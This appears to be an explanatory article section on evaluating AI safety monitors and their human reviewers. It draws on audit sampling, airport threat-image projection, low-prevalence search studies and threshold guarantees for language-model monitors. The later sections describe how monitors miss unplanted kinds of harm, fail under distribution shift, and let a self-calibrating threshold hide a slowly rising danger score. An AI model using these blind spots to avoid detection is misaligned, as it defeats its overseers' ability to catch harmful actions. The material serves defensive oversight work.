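| Just below the alarm threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Middling | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
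| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 130 missed cases. The auditors deliberately looked where harm was most likely, so without the weights, the five harmful actions they found among 3,000 would give an estimate that is too high, at 1,667 in the million.

An audited action's weight is one divided by its chance of being audited. A missed harmful action with a chance π of being audited counts as 1/π when it is selected, so it adds π × 1/π = 1 to the estimate on average, whatever its score. This holds only if every action has some chance of selection, so auditors can't exclude low-scoring actions.

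Such an audit is also weakest for low-scoring actions. If a sample of 1,000 of the 900,000 low-scoring actions contains no misses, there could still be up to 2,700 among the 900,000. Sampling by score works well if most missed cases scored just below the alarm threshold, but much less well if the monitor gives some kinds of harm very low scores.

### Planted test cases at airports

An assessor can plant harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches, instead of searching for natural misses. At the base rate in the example, it would take about 30 million actions to get 300 natural harmful ones. An engineer could plant 300 in an afternoon, and the assessor would already know the answers, as with seed questions.

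For decades, airports have checked screeners with threat image projection, a system that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of real passengers' bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

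In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted threat images. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. The system planted images in 2.9% of bags, so a screener sees 100 of them in about 3,400 bags.

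Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, call for a higher standard, ideally above 0.9. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability rises to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so reaching 0.9 would take about 390 images. The images also have to be hard enough. If nearly everyone finds nearly all of them, the scores can't separate the screeners.

Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were more likely to catch the real items. This is encouraging, since screeners at another airport had thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

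Covert tests can also mislead. The Transportation Security Administration concluded that one of its covert testing programmes had probably produced pass rates higher than screeners' true performance, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The data airports submitted on planted images were also incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. The agency later analysed several months of those data and concluded that planted images keep screeners alert but provide little guidance on what to train them in.

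The biggest limitation of testing an AI monitor with planted cases is that they measure detection only of the kinds of harm someone thought to plant. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of planted cases, and reviewers confirm 99 genuine alarms in real use. The assessor would conclude that the monitor missed one of 100 harmful actions. But if half of all harmful actions were of a kind nobody had planted, and the monitor caught only 10% of those, the same 99 genuine alarms would imply about 83 misses.

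### People miss more when targets are rare

Planted cases also change the job they are meant to measure, because they make threats more common. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare. In the first such experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

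Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The second session took place in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed every patient was real.

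The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. Players of the smartphone game Airport Scanner, who search luggage for prohibited items, found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the paper behind these figures, used millions of trials and found that detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

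| Search | Share of images with the target | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search | 50% | 7% |
| Laboratory search | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms, in a laboratory | 50% | 12% |
| Mammograms, in a clinic | about 1% | 30% |
| Game, commoner items | over 1% for each item | 8% |
| Game, rarest items | under 0.15% for each item | 73% |

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, and few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

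Under the base-rate correction, a searcher should require stronger evidence when targets are rare. But missing a cancer or a bomb does far more harm than a false alarm, so a searcher who reports only the targets that are probably there will report too few.

An AI monitor that judges each action in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier harmless actions, so it need not suffer from this effect, but the people who review its alarms might. If 1% of alarms were real, real alarms would be about as rare for them as the targets were when the radiologists missed 30%. If the reviewers also dismissed 30% of real alarms, the share of harmful actions caught would fall from 99% to 69%. Reading logs differs from searching images, so the loss could be smaller or larger. An assessor could measure it by planting known harmful actions among the alarms. People who audit unflagged actions see even fewer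 harmful ones.

### Remedies for missed targets

Most attempts to reduce these misses have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review many of them in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It didn't help to show searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, to split the image in half, or to make people wait before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which item looked *most* like the target eliminated the effect, but that method has people pick an item in every image. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

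Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, have worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only this one raised detection, although it also raised false alarms. Newly trained airport screeners also did better during such a burst, and Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement lasted after threats became rare again.

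The feedback has to come at the right time. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer makes the effect worse when targets are rare throughout, probably because it keeps confirming that nothing was there.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets scattered through the work would help as much as a burst. Students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the real displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts, each followed by feedback, improved detection of the real ones about as much as a burst did, without more false alarms.

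In a second experiment with two targets, T and O, planting only one kind led people to find more real targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target that had been planted most often. So planting one kind of harm may improve reviewers' detection of that kind alone, and their scores on planted cases would then overstate how well they find other kinds of harm.

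### Guarantees for monitors of language models

Statistical methods can set a monitor's alarm threshold to keep its error rate below a chosen limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version. While a language model writes an answer, a second model repeatedly estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold.

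Repeated checks create repeated chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of one, 50 checks would flag 39% of harmless answers. Schirmer and colleagues therefore count errors over whole answers. They take n harmless answers with known labels and choose the highest threshold at which

(number falsely flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 999 harmless answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The false-alarm rate on new answers will then be at most 5%, averaged over the sets of labelled answers that might have been drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but generally flags less and needs more labelled data.

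A monitor can stay within its limit on false alarms and still miss many real cases. In tests on harmful content, false alarms stayed within the limit on both datasets. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers when the second model had been trained on the same collection of data, but fewer than 80% in red-team conversations, where it used a general-purpose safety model. The limit also doesn't ensure that most alarms are real. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

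The same method can use labelled harmful answers to limit misses instead. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models with such a guarantee. When they tested the method on mathematical mistakes, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms.

This guarantee is hard to obtain when harmful actions are rare. By the formula, a 1% limit on misses requires at least 99 harmful examples, even if the monitor catches every one. Collecting them from real use would require labelling about ten million actions. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution, so it may not hold if developers write the examples themselves, as they will be tempted to do. Monitors have already missed harmful behaviour that was unlike their test cases.

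*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity, is careful about this assumption. The researchers claimed no guarantee for one of their test sets because it overlapped with the training data. They also treated the false-alarm rate on new cases as a check on whether the threshold had transferred, not as proof that the two distributions were the same.

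Some monitors avoid the assumption by adjusting their own threshold as they run. The threshold rises a little after each alarm and falls very slightly after each action without one, which keeps the alarm rate near a target such as 1%. This needs no labels and works however the actions change. But *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that the same mechanism can hide a growing problem. If the danger scores rise permanently, the number of extra alarms is about the size of the rise divided by the adjustment step. With a step of 0.01, a rise of 0.5 produces about 50 extra alarms, after which the threshold has adjusted to the new level. If the rise is spread evenly over 500,000 actions, those 50 alarms are scattered among 5,000 ordinary ones, and the alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.01%.
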